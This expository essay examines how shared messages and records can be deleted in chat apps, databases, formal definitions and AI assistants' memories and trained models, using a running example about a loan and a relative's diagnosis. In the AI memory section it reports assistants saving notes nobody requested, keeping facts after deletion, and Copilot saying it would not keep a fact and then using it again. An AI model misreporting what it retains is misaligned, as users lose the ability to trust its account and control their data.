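Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, defended unlimited deletion with the example of a hasty text to a girlfriend at school that resurfaces to harm its author when he runs for mayor in 2030. People change, and a message can embarrass its author long after its context is lost. The paper *Deletion Considered Harmful* (2025), though otherwise sceptical of deletion, cites 2023 research by Warner and colleagues, which found that people go back and delete messages more because of social anxiety and changed circumstances than to keep their files in order.

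Some of the strongest cases come from relationships. In *Delete it and move on* (2024), Coduto and McDonald surveyed 310 American adults who had exchanged sexual messages in the past year. They started from the observation that these messages can cause anxiety or fear after a break-up, when people no longer trust the person who has them. A two-day limit on deletion rarely helps, since few relationships end within two days of a message being sent. Someone who has left a violent partner may also need to remove an address from an old thread, preferably without triggering an alert.

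However, the violent partner can use the same feature. On Telegram he could delete every threat he sent, together with her replies, and leave her with nothing to show the police. On WhatsApp he would have to delete the messages within about two days, and he would leave markers showing that he deleted something but not what it was. A litigation hold may come too late to save the messages, so recipients of threats do best to take screenshots at once. On Signal, a quoted reply also preserves the original.

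People also lose things they would have liked to keep. Exclaimer (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain and the United States and found that 18% had permanently lost an important message through a deleted thread, a closed account or a new device. One respondent had lost a message from a relative who later died. The survey also found that 38% had at some time chosen email over another service to have a permanent record, though Exclaimer sells email software and has an obvious interest in that figure. As *Deletion Considered Harmful* points out, deletion is an irreversible decision about what will matter later, and in a shared thread one person makes that decision for everybody.

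On balance, the best existing design for a message like Ana's seems to be a short period in which senders can delete freely, leaving a marker. This lets her remove a message she sent by mistake or came to regret overnight, when Ben has hardly begun to rely on her promise. The marker is somewhat awkward for her, but it keeps him from discovering the loss too late. Telegram's rule gives more freedom to people with good reasons to unsend a message, but it gives the same freedom to people with bad reasons, and the app has no way to distinguish the two.

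The time limit is harder to defend for material that was never useful to the recipient, such as intimate photos or Dan's diagnosis. After the two days, an app could let Ana ask Ben and Chloe to delete a specific sentence, and each could accept or refuse with one tap.

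## Databases in which a record has several owners

Deleting a single message takes one decision by one person. But when Ana closes her whole account, the provider's software processes every database row that involves her, following rules that developers wrote in advance. Nobody reviews the rows individually, so for shared records those rules largely determine whose claim prevails.

### Closing Ana's account

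Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use a chat app that stores messages on the provider's server, in four tables:

| Table | What each row holds | Rows in the example |
|---|---|---|
| users | An account | 1 Ana, 2 Ben, 3 Chloe |
| chats | A chat and one of its members | Chat 7 with user 1, with user 2 and with user 3 |
| messages | Chat, author and text | 41: chat 7, author 1, the diagnosis and the promise. 42: chat 7, author 2, "June is fine" |
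| mentions | A message and a person it describes | 41: Dan, no account |

The author number in message 41 is a foreign key, which means it points to a row in another table, in this case Ana's row in the users table. The software follows these keys to find Ana's data. Few apps have anything like the mentions table, except to record people whom a writer tags. The example includes it to show what the software could do for Dan if it had a record of him.

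Assume that every member of a chat counts as an owner of everything in it. Ana's departure then has different effects under three common policies:

| Policy | Ana's message | Ben's reply | Dan's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete with any owner | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Delete with the last owner | Stays under her name | Stays | Stays until Ben and Chloe have left too |
| Keep and anonymise the leaver | Stays, from "former member" | Stays | Stays |

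Deleting a record when any of its owners is deleted gives Ana and Dan what they want, but anyone in the chat could then destroy Ben's proof, as Chloe would if she closed her account for an unrelated reason. Deleting the record only when its last owner is deleted protects Ben and Chloe but does nothing for Dan. Anonymising it hides Ana only from strangers, such as someone who steals the database, because Ben and Chloe already know she promised to repay the loan. It also leaves Ben with a record that doesn't show who made the promise.

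Dan cannot set off any of these policies, because he has no account to close.

### Declaring who owns a row

Many companies write their own code for account deletion, which is easy to get wrong. Dak Albab, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *K9db*, describe Shuup, an online shop platform whose developers spent three years on a 4,000-line module for GDPR requests. The module still left customers' earlier addresses readable after anonymising their accounts. K9db is a database that handles such requests itself. Developers add a few declarations to the table layout, and the database uses them to determine which rows to hand over or delete when somebody asks.

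The main declaration, OWNED_BY, marks a foreign key as pointing to an owner. A row with several owners stays in the database until the last one leaves. ACCESSED_BY marks people who may see a row and receive a copy on request, but the row can be deleted while they remain. ON DEL makes the database either blank chosen columns or delete the row at once when a particular owner leaves. Each policy for Ana's chat therefore takes a line or two.

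The applications that Dak Albab and colleagues tried show that developers treat similar records differently. For the discussion site Lobsters, the researchers declared the sender and receiver joint owners of a private message. K9db hides the identity of whichever one leaves first, which combines the last-owner rule with anonymising. In the file-sharing program ownCloud, the person who uploads a file owns it and others only have access, so the file disappears for everyone when the uploader leaves. Members of an ownCloud group own the group jointly, while in the chat program ghChat only the administrator owns a group. None of these choices is obviously wrong, but a user like Ben would have to read the table layout to learn which one applies to him.

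K9db stores each person's rows in a separate "micro-database", encrypted with that person's own key. If Ana, Ben and Chloe jointly owned Ana's message, K9db would put a copy in each of their micro-databases. When Ana leaves, K9db deletes her copy, destroys her key, and anonymises her in the other two copies. Destroying the key also makes her micro-database unreadable in old backups. This works less well for shared rows, because a backup made before she left would presumably still contain Ben's copy, encrypted with his key and showing her name.

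Dak Albab and colleagues tested K9db on a model of Lobsters with 15,000 users. For the 1,000 users with the most data, K9db took 45 milliseconds on average to delete everything it should. Most pages loaded about as fast as with MariaDB, a widely used database, or faster, but the slowest comment pages took 2.1 times as long because K9db had to decrypt thousands of rows. It also used about twice as much memory as a common caching set-up. Shuup needed declarations on only 17 of its 278 tables, and K9db then anonymised the old addresses correctly. These are good results for a prototype, but K9db could not yet change its table layout after launch, which live apps often need to do.

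K9db can treat people without accounts as data subjects, as it does for Shuup's guest customers, so in principle a developer could give Dan a row and a claim. But K9db redacts whole columns, and the diagnosis and the promise are in the same text column of the same row, so blanking one would blank the other. The app would have to split messages into smaller pieces before storing them, and something would first have to find the mentions of Dan in the text. The Brown University group behind K9db also works with a tool called Paralegal, which checks application code against a privacy policy, but it does not find mentions of people in text either.

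### Checking the declarations at Facebook

A declaration helps only if developers remember to make it and get it right. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) reports that between April and July 2019, when the system didn't require a declaration, Instagram developers created 70 new kinds of link between pieces of data and forgot to specify how deletion should work for 56 of them. When the system forced developers to choose, they chose correctly 97.6% of the time, which still meant about two mistakes a day at the rate Facebook was adding links.

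Facebook treats much of its data as objects, such as users and photos, joined by links. DELF, its deletion system, makes developers label each kind of link, and the three main labels come close to the three policies for Ana's chat:

- **Deep.** Deleting an object also deletes whatever it links to. If the link from a member to a message is deep, the message goes when any member leaves.
- **Refcount.** The message goes when the last member linked to it does.
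- **Shallow.** Only the link goes. The message stays, but nothing connects it to Ana except its own text.

DELF then looks for mistakes. While developers are still designing a feature, it checks that every type of object has at least one route to deletion. Of 151 new object types, 94 (62%) failed this check, and developers had to correct them. Once the feature is running, DELF compares the labels with what people do. If a link and the object it points to are always created together, as when a user uploads a photo, the link should probably be deep. If many people link to the same object, as when they like a photo, the link should probably be shallow. On a sample of 4,000 kinds of link, DELF labelled about three quarters correctly, and 95% of the labels it assigned matched the developers' labels. The developers' labels contain some errors too, so the true accuracy may be slightly different.

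Between May 2018 and April 2019, DELF found 3,266 cases in which developers had not provided for deleting a link. In one, Facebook was about to launch its dating service with a mailbox that the software would not have deleted, so Facebook would have kept the private messages of everyone who closed a dating account.

The opposite mistake can let one person delete another's data. In October 2019 Instagram's developers reused a deep link, meant for photos posted in a discussion thread, for a new feature that let people share other people's photos. Anyone who shared a photo could then delete the original by deleting their own thread. About 17,000 photos disappeared this way, including some with tens of millions of likes and comments. DELF can check whether a person who creates a deep link is allowed to delete the object it points to, but this check was not yet active on Instagram.

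Facebook recovered the deleted photos in about ten days because DELF, its deletion framework, keeps an encrypted log of every deletion for 90 days. In another case, a bug deleted the wrong videos for two years before anyone noticed, and many could not be recovered. Of some 12 billion deletions that finished on 31 July 2019, 86% took less than 45 seconds, and all but about one in ten million finished within 90 days.

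DELF is good at finding records that nobody remembered to delete, but a shared message would probably confuse its guesses. Every member's link to Ana's message would be created when she sent it, which suggests a deep link, but several people would be linked to the same message, which suggests a shallow one. DELF makes no guess when its clues conflict. That seems right, because patterns in the data cannot settle whether it is fair for Ben to lose the message. The 90-day log could help more. Facebook built it to repair its own errors, but a provider could use the same period to let Ben object before the message is gone for good.

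A later system, Edna, makes anonymising reversible. Tsai, Gross and colleagues (2023) added it to three real web applications, which could then disguise a user's data and restore it later. This would suit Ana if she might come back. It would suit Dan less, because deleting the diagnosis everywhere would ensure that nobody could restore it.

### Recomputing a deleted value

Even if the software deletes every row it should, the remaining rows may reveal the deleted value. Suppose Ben records in the app's ledger that Ana owes him 2,000 euros and Chloe owes him 500, and later adds that he is owed 2,500 in all. If Ana has her entry deleted, anyone who can read the other two can subtract 500 from 2,500 and learn that she owed 2,000. The result is exact, whereas data about a person's relatives usually allows only a guess about that person.

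*Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, pre-insertion post-erasure equivalence, for such cases. After a deletion, nobody should be able to infer the value from the database in a way that was not already possible when the value was first inserted. Let *B* be the set of dependencies that bore on the value when someone first inserted it, and let *A* be the set that would bear on it if someone reinserted it after the deletion. The standard requires *A* to be a subset of *B*.

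Deleting one piece of data can require deleting another, depending on the order in which they were entered. Suppose a database contains the rule that people in the city of Irvine have the area code 714 or 949. Alice enters her area code, 949, then her city, Irvine, and later asks for the area code to be deleted. The software has to delete the city as well, because it narrows the area code down to two possibilities and was not in the database when she entered the code. If she had entered the city first, it could stay, because the code could already be narrowed down that far before she entered it.

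This is a sensible standard for a holder to aim for. It requires the holder to undo only what storing the value added, not to remove everything the world knows about Alice. By the same test, the holder has to deal with Ben's total, because Ben wrote it after Ana's entry and it made the subtraction possible.

The software finds out what else to delete as follows:

1. Starting from the deleted value, it collects every rule that links this value to others, then the rules that link those others to further values, and so on.
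2. It drops any rule whose values were all in the database before the deleted one, since that inference was already possible.
3. It works out what each remaining value would cost to delete. The cost is 1 for the value itself, plus the cheapest way of stopping anyone from recomputing it in turn.
4. It goes back to the original value and breaks each rule by deleting the cheapest value that the rule needs, then does the same for the values it has just deleted.

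In the ledger, recovering Ana's debt takes both the total and Chloe's debt, so deleting either is enough to hide it. Suppose Ben has also written the total in a second note. Hiding the total then requires two deletions, while hiding Chloe's debt requires one. The software would therefore delete the record of what Chloe owes Ben to protect Ana. That is the smallest deletion, but it is plainly unfair to Ben, who loses a second debt from his ledger because Ana wanted privacy. Chakraborty and colleagues allow each value to have its own deletion cost, so a provider could assign a high cost to data that other people rely on. But whoever sets those costs is still deciding between Ana and Ben, only less visibly.

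Finding the smallest set of extra deletions is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The procedure above finds it whenever the rules are not circular, and a faster version may sometimes delete more than necessary. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the average number of extra deletions per value was low across five data sets. The rules must come either from people who know the data or from software that searches it for patterns. A rule about ledger columns would not catch a message in which Ben writes "thanks, the 2,000 can wait".

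Extra deletions can also reveal information. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a staff table from which someone wants a salary band deleted. If an employee's team and job title predict the band only for better-paid staff, and the software blanks both to prevent the inference, anyone who sees the blanks can conclude that this employee is among the better paid. The paper compares K9db, DELF, Edna and several other systems, and none of them limits what the pattern of deletions reveals.

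A complete deletion may not stay complete. If Ben writes down next month that his friends still owe him 2,500 euros, Ana's debt can be worked out again. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore suggest that a holder should maintain erasure over time, which would mean checking new data against old deletions. To do so, the holder would have to keep some information about what it deleted, just as a company has to recognise Dan to stop guessing about him.

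### Defining complete deletion

Cryptographers have tried to define deletion without reference to any particular database. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, start from the idea that deletion should leave no trace. They compare a real world, in which a person gives a company data and later has it deleted, with an ideal world, in which that person never contacts the company. The company has deleted the data properly if nobody, or hardly anybody, could tell the two worlds apart by looking at the company's memory together with everything everybody else has seen.

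Garg and colleagues' definition of deletion is much stricter than removing a row. If a company stores files side by side and wipes one, the gap can reveal that a file existed and how large it was. The company must also delete anything it inferred from the data, which the researchers think is more than the GDPR requires. It may not share the data with anyone else, because it could not then undo the consequences. A modified version of the definition allows sharing with companies that also delete on request.

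This standard is clear and attainable for a private note that only Ana can see, but impossible to meet for a message to Ben. Ben has read the message, and in the ideal world he never received it, so the two worlds differ even if the company erases every trace from its servers. His reply, "June is fine", would not exist in the ideal world either, nor would a notice that somebody had deleted a message. The modified version would not help, because it would require Ben to delete on request too, and he cannot undo having read the message.

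Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, point out that the definition rules out every social network and messaging app for this reason. They argue that it confuses whether a company deletes data with whether it keeps data private, and they define deletion on its own. Their test covers only the company's memory after the deletion. Suppose a program receives everything that everybody else has seen, but nothing that passed only between Ana and the company. If the program can produce a memory that nobody can distinguish from the company's real one, the company has kept nothing about Ana that it could not have learned from other people.

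Under this weaker definition, the company could apparently keep Ana's message in Ben's account, because Ben has seen it and the program could copy it from what he saw. The company would still have to remove what only it knew, such as a draft she never sent or the times at which she opened the app. This is close to the last-owner policy with thorough removal of the company's internal data, and matches what most people would expect of a messaging service. Godin and Lamontagne also show that a company can meet the definition by storing data only in structures whose layout does not depend on the order in which items were added and removed, so that a deletion leaves no gap that reveals it.

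Oddly, under this definition, the company could keep its own copy of Ana's data and still pass the test if it had sold the data to an advertiser, because the advertiser would count among the people who have seen it. Godin and Lamontagne intend their definition to be combined with a separate privacy rule, and stress that it does not excuse a company from respecting privacy. For shared records, the outcome would depend mostly on the privacy rule, since that rule would have to distinguish Ben, whom Ana chose to tell, from an advertiser she did not choose to tell.

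Neither definition covers whether a company should grant a deletion request. Garg and colleagues deliberately leave that question out and assume that the company has already decided to delete the data and is honest about doing so. The mathematics therefore doesn't address Ben's need for proof.

Dan is even worse off. Both definitions concern data that the person asking for deletion supplied, and Godin and Lamontagne explicitly exclude data that others uploaded about someone. Dan gave the company nothing, so the world in which he never contacted it is the real one, where his diagnosis is still on the server. A company could satisfy either definition for him by doing nothing. A definition that worked for people mentioned in others' data would need a different comparison, perhaps with a world in which Ana had written to her friends about the loan without mentioning her brother.

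## Deleting shared information from AI memory, logs and models

Deleting information from an AI assistant is harder than deleting it from a chat app or a database, because the assistant writes new text from what it reads. Ben's assistant may turn Ana's message into a reply, a note and a line in a profile, which may not repeat her words. Removing Dan's diagnosis means finding all of these, and only Ben has the controls to do that. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on AI systems that keep information between tasks and found that more of them dealt with collecting and retrieving information than with giving it up.

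### The path of Ana's message

Suppose Ben uses ChatGPT, pastes the group chat into it and asks when he will get his money back. Up to seven kinds of copy could result:

| Copy | What it holds | What Ben can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Ana's whole message and ChatGPT's reply | Delete the chat, which OpenAI then removes within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Log | A technical record, including of memories he has deleted | Wait up to 30 days |
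| Saved memory | An extracted fact, such as "Ana's brother Dan has epilepsy" | Delete it separately |
| Memory summary | An overview of Ben's life that ChatGPT keeps updating | Correct or delete it separately |
| Search index | Lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text, used to find relevant ones | Nothing directly |
| Backup | Older versions of any of these | Nothing directly |
| Training data | Chats and memories that OpenAI uses to improve its models | Turn off a setting in advance |

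OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the 30-day period for deleted chats. The only backup period it gives is up to 30 more days, for files that business customers save to their library. OpenAI's help page on memory has the other rules.

Deleting the chat does not delete the saved memory, or vice versa. To remove Dan's diagnosis completely, Ben has to delete both and then check the summary, his archived chats, his saved files and any connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Turning memory off leaves the chats in place, and if Ben turns memory on again later, ChatGPT may write new notes from them. The diagnosis could then return, much as the Belgian telephone number did.

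If ChatGPT read the thread through a connected app, disconnecting the app stops it from reading more, but OpenAI keeps the conversations that used the app's data until the user deletes them.

The 30-day rule doesn't apply to chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons, as it had to during the New York Times case, or to chats that it has already "de-identified" and separated from the user's account. De-identifying a chat this way protects Ben much better than Dan, whom the text may still name.

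The controls are also too coarse for a shared record. Ohrimenko (2026) points out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that ChatGPT users cannot delete a single message without deleting the whole conversation. Ben would have to delete everything else in the conversation to remove half a sentence about Dan. Google's Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but the diagnosis and the promise are in the same prompt, so Ben could not delete one and keep the other.

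A temporary chat would have avoided most of this. OpenAI says that these chats create no memories and that it does not use them to train its models, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. But Ben would have had to choose one before he pasted the thread, and he had no reason to think of it because he only wanted to know about his money.

### Notes that nobody asked for

Ben probably didn't ask for the note about Dan either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained them through their GDPR right of access and then donated them. The files record every change to the saved memories, so the researchers could read the message just before each one. Only 84 of the 2,050 memory entries (4%) followed a message with words like "remember", "store" or "note that".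 ChatGPT added the other 96% without a detectable request, though the true share of unrequested entries may be slightly lower because a search for such words misses unusual phrasings.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data, and 7% contained data in the GDPR's sensitive categories, most often about health. Roughly a third of the participants had health information in their saved memories, although OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information unprompted. These shares are approximate, because another AI model classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average. Dash and colleagues classified the entries by kind of data, not by whose data it was, so their figures don't show how many entries described someone like Dan.

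The AI judge rated 77% of the entries as things the user had stated or nearly stated and 14% as reasonable inferences. The other 9% had little or no support in the conversation, though a few of those may have come from uploaded files that the judge did not see. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. A user can correct a mistake like this, but Dan would not know that an entry about him needed correcting.

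Small changes of wording matter in health information. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined the donated histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also found that ChatGPT created over 95% of memory entries without a request. They report that it condensed passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnoses. If Ana had written that Dan had a seizure last week, the note could have become "Dan has epilepsy", which does not follow from a single seizure.

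A friend's choice of words can also prompt an assistant to save a note. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, opened accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, and gave them details of invented people. In some conversations they pasted in text containing a phrase such as "remember" or "save this". Copilot stored 25% more of the sensitive details when such a phrase was present, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. People often use these phrases with each other. If Ana's message to Ben and Chloe had begun "remember that Dan has epilepsy", Ben's assistant might have treated it as an instruction.

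Ben could look through his saved memories and delete the one about Dan, but he might not find everything. Jarin and colleagues found that the memories users could see contained about 20% less information, on average, than the assistants had stored. OpenAI warns that its memory summary may leave out details. That summary is gradually replacing the list of separate entries that Dash and colleagues studied, where a user could at least see a single fact and delete it.

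### What remains after an ordinary deletion

Jarin and colleagues also deleted everything the controls allowed and then questioned the assistants again. They had given their invented people rare details that a model was unlikely to guess, so that a correct answer could come only from the account. Deletion removed most of the information, but all five assistants still revealed some of it, including details about health and self-harm.

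Ohrimenko found the same problem in individual tests. When she asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, the fact reappeared in the next exchange. When she removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories, Copilot replied that it would not keep it, but used it again because the fact was still in the chat history. After she deleted the Gemini prompts that mentioned Paris, later replies still revealed where the user lived.

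A fact can persist after the message that stated it is deleted, because an assistant rereads earlier text, including its own replies, each time it answers. For example, a user writes "I live in Paris", the assistant suggests a walk along the Seine, and a later answer builds on that suggestion. Deleting the user's message leaves both replies in place. A system that sees only the last few messages has this problem too, because each reply can carry the fact forward to the next.

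Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that records which earlier messages the model was given when it wrote each reply. To delete a message, the system follows these links and removes every reply that depended on it, directly or through other replies. DeLLM gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages at a time, because otherwise replies in a long conversation would soon depend on everything before them.

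Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. She had the systems delete one statement per person and then asked about it. An ordinary assistant that still had the conversation in view answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even though it had been instructed to remove information on request. DeLLM answered 2.5% correctly, close to the 1% to 1.7% that a model scored by guessing, and it lost almost nothing else. Deleting every message that resembled the request could match DeLLM's forgetting only by removing so much that accuracy on the facts people wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%. Ohrimenko used two small OpenAI models, but the ordinary assistant's failure has little to do with size, since the deleted statements were still in its history.

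DeLLM prevents the assistant from using a deleted fact, but other copies may still exist on the disk. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested what a thief could recover. The researchers inserted 35 secrets, such as the code to an apartment door, into five very long conversations totaling 128 sessions, and had a small open model write notes about each session. The model copied 14 secrets exactly into its notes and recorded at least the topic of 22. The researchers then deleted the 35 messages containing the secrets and searched the system's files as a thief would.

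Ordinary deletion left some information about each of the 35 secrets recoverable, because the database had only marked the space as free and the search index still held the numbers that represented each message. Encrypting every item separately and destroying the keys of the deleted ones removed these leftovers, but 22 secrets could still be traced because the notes had their own keys.

The common open-source memory program mem0 also failed to delete secrets fully. When given a command to delete the notes on two messages that contained three secrets, it removed the notes from view but kept all three secrets in its files, because its delete command writes the old text into a history of its memories.

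### Encryption keys that follow the information

Ameur and colleagues' own scheme, LinEra, left none of the 35 secrets recoverable. It makes the key of each note depend on the keys of everything the model read while writing it:

1. Each incoming message gets its own key, which the system computes from one master secret.
2. When the model writes a note, the system computes the note's key from the keys of all the messages and notes that the model could see at the time.
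3. To forget a message, the system replaces the master secret with a reduced version, which can compute every message's key except that one.
4. Every note whose key depended on the forgotten message becomes unreadable, and so does every note based on those notes.

The third step derives the message keys from a master secret through a tree that can only be computed downwards. Suppose there are four messages. The master secret produces a left seed, which produces keys 1 and 2, and a right seed, which produces keys 3 and 4. To forget message 1, the system keeps the right seed and key 2 and destroys the master secret and the left seed. It still has key 2 and can compute keys 3 and 4, but nobody can work out key 1 from what remains.

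The scheme's main advantage is that the system never has to find the copies. An old backup of Ben's notes would still exist, but nobody could read any notes that depended on Ana's message. In a larger test with 71 secrets and a bigger model, 70 secrets were recoverable after ordinary deletion and 67 with separate keys, while LinEra again left none.

LinEra also deletes notes that contain none of the forgotten information but came from the same reading of the messages. Forgetting the 35 messages erased 526 items. If a note is based on *f* messages and the user forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the note survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When 1% of messages are forgotten, a note based on four messages survives about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), while a summary based on a hundred survives only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In the experiment, forgetting 1% of the messages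 erased 74.8% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions together with earlier summaries, but only about 4% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time. The assistant also answered better with the shorter notes. Having it rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages restored most of the lost quality.

Rewriting doesn't solve Ben's problem. The diagnosis and the promise came in one message with one key, so forgetting that message would make both unreadable, along with any note about the loan, and leave nothing from which to rewrite the note. The assistant would have to recognise the half about Dan and store it separately from the start. The database K9db has the same difficulty.

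### Clues in the messages that stay

Both systems track what the model wrote, so they can't help when people's own messages reveal the secret. Suppose Ben's assistant deletes the diagnosis but keeps three other messages. Chloe asks whether the party will have strobe lights because Dan is coming, Ana mentions that her brother may not drive until the spring, and Ben offers to take Dan to the neurologist. Nobody based these messages on Ana's original one, so no chain of notes or keys connects them to it, but together they suggest that Dan has epilepsy.

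*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 456 invented secrets hidden in 15 long conversations, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life. Besides the message that stated it, each secret had about eight clues, which were spread over different days and harmless on their own. On average, a secret could be worked out from any of about 16 combinations of two to five clues. In one example, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and other messages reveal that the owner is married to the company's finance chief.

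The researchers tested five ways of organising memory with four recent models. In each case, they deleted the message that stated the secret and any notes based on it, then asked a multiple-choice question about the secret in two ways. In one, the assistant searched its own memory as usual. In the other, the researchers gave the same model all the remaining clues.

With the simplest design, which stores every message word for word, the assistant answered 91% to 95% of the questions correctly before the deletion and 57% to 60% afterwards. When the researchers gave the model the clues, it answered 96% to 99% correctly. Deleting ten more messages, which the model chose from the twenty its search returned, cut accuracy to about 10% without the clues supplied and 41% to 46% with them. The assistant would then appear to have forgotten, although nearly half the secrets could still be recovered from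 its memory. Across all five designs, accuracy with the clues supplied was 39% to 76% after the extra deletions.

Ten extra deletions should have been enough, since deleting at most five perfectly chosen messages would have protected any of the secrets. They failed mainly because the search looks for messages that resemble the request, and good clues often share few words with it. A search for "Dan's epilepsy" is unlikely to return a question about strobe lights. Letting the model choose from sixty messages instead of twenty reduced what it could still infer by 12 to 24 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest following names instead of wording, which would probably work well for Dan because he appears in all three messages.

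The experiment measures how hard deletion is when clues exist, but not how common clues are, because the researchers planted them. Many real secrets may leave one clue or none. But friends who have written to each other for years have probably left more, and memory systems are designed to bring such messages together.

It is also unclear whether Dan should be able to have the clues deleted. Chloe's question about the lights is her own message, and it was considerate. Under the standard that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for databases, a holder has to undo only the inferences that were not possible when the deleted fact first arrived. Messages from before Ana's could then stay, while later ones might have to go. This limit on what Dan can ask is defensible, but it protects him least among people who already partly knew.

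### Dan in several people's memories

All these methods assume that the person who wants the deletion has the account. Dan has none, so he can't open Ben's memory settings or question the assistant as the researchers did. Ana, Ben and Chloe may also each have an assistant with its own note, possibly from different companies. LinEra would keep a separate secret for each user, so destroying a key in Ben's account would not affect Chloe's. This separation is reasonable because Ben should not be able to delete Chloe's notes, but it means that Dan may need three separate deletions.

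*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes people disclosing sensitive facts about others in ordinary ways, such as when they ask a chatbot for help with an e-mail. Once a chatbot has stored a memory, it can bring it up in unrelated conversations. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports this happening to disabled users, one of whom wanted the assistant at least to explain why it was raising an old subject. A person whom someone else has told the assistant about has no way to ask for that explanation.

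An assistant can also send the contents of a note to people outside the account. When Jarin and colleagues let Gemini write and send e-mails for their invented users, 31.9% of the stored details they tested for reached the recipient. If Ben's assistant mentioned Dan's epilepsy in an e-mail to someone at Dan's workplace, deleting the note would not undo the disclosure.

A company could in theory search all its users' saved memories for mentions of Dan, but it would have to read millions of people's private notes and would probably delete some about the wrong man. It seems better for Dan to name the accounts to search, although he would then have to tell the company who his sister's friends are, and Ben might notice that something was missing.

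Assistants could make this easier by labeling each note with the names of the people it describes, like the mentions table in the chat database. A central list would be dangerous because it would amount to a file on what everyone had said about Dan. The danger would be much smaller if the labels stayed inside each user's account and the company searched them only after a request. Leaving sensitive topics out of the notes by default, as Anthropic does, is simpler, and it works even if Dan never finds out that someone discussed him.

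### When a message has trained a model

If Ben leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may use his chats and memories to train its models. Ana and Dan cannot refuse, because only Ben controls the setting. In South Korea, a company trained a chatbot called Lee Luda on private messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Many of the messages came from people who had uploaded their conversations so that another of the company's apps could analyse their relationships. The other people in those conversations had not agreed to the upload or the training. Users later accused the chatbot of revealing addresses and bank details.

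Training spreads the effect of each text over billions of weights, so a trained model has no separate record of the text to delete, and deleting the original chat doesn't reverse the effect. The sure way to remove a text's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. In machine unlearning, developers try to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, they run training in reverse on the unwanted text to make the model less likely to produce it.

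A single chat message is unlikely to leave a clear trace in a model, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Unlearning therefore matters most for facts that several people have repeated, which are also the hardest to remove. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have all told an assistant about Dan's epilepsy, unlearning Ana's message would not remove what the model learned from Ben and Chloe.

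Another problem is that a model may be able to infer a deleted fact from others it still knows. Suppose a model has learned that Maria is the mother of Ana and Dan, and that Ana is Dan's sister. Making it forget that Ana is Dan's sister achieves little, because it can infer this from their having the same mother. Researchers call unlearning superficial if the model merely stops stating a fact, and deep if it also can't infer the fact from what it still knows. Deep unlearning here requires removing Maria's link to Ana or to Dan as well.

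*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on an invented set of family relationships and biographies, in which removing one fact can require removing more than ten others. None of the methods could deeply unlearn even a single fact without seriously damaging the model's other knowledge. When one method, gradient ascent, had removed at least 80% of the facts it needed to, two models with 7 and 8 billion weights still answered over 80% of questions about people's biographies correctly, but only about 60% of those about other family relationships. The damage was greatest to the facts most closely related to the target, which in a family are facts about relatives.

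Qiu, Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with PISTOL, a method for generating data sets of linked contracts. They trained models on invented sales and employment contracts, some of which shared a party, and then tried to remove individual contracts. Contracts with many links to others were harder to remove. If Ben had lent money to both Ana and Chloe, a model that unlearned Ana's debt might also lose some information about Chloe's.

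Newer work tries to choose more carefully what to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes deep unlearning as searching backwards from the unwanted fact to the facts that support it, then removing only enough of them to stop the model from reconstructing it. This resembles the database method that deleted Chloe's debt to hide Ana's, and it raises the same objection. To stop a model from inferring that Ana is Dan's sister, the method has to remove from Maria's information either that Ana is her daughter or that Dan is her son, and that choice is not purely technical.

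Other results make it hard to promise anyone that unlearning has worked. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several weaknesses:

- Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and this can bring unlearned facts back.
- A fact that a model has unlearned in one language may survive in another.
- Requests arrive one after another, and current methods cope badly with a long series of them.
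- Most experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The result also depends on the order in which the model learned its training material. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained six copies of a small model on the same material, each in a different order, and then applied the same unlearning method to all of them. In four copies, only the targeted answers became less likely, but in the other two, closely related answers did too. Two companies could therefore use the same method on the same data and get different results, and neither could be sure that its model matched one never trained on that data.

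A company can block outputs that mention Dan, but it has to specify whom and what to block, and the fact stays in the model's weights. In practice, it may be better to focus on the next model. Companies replace their models often, so if Ben deletes the chat in time, the company can leave it out of the next training run, and the old model eventually goes out of use.

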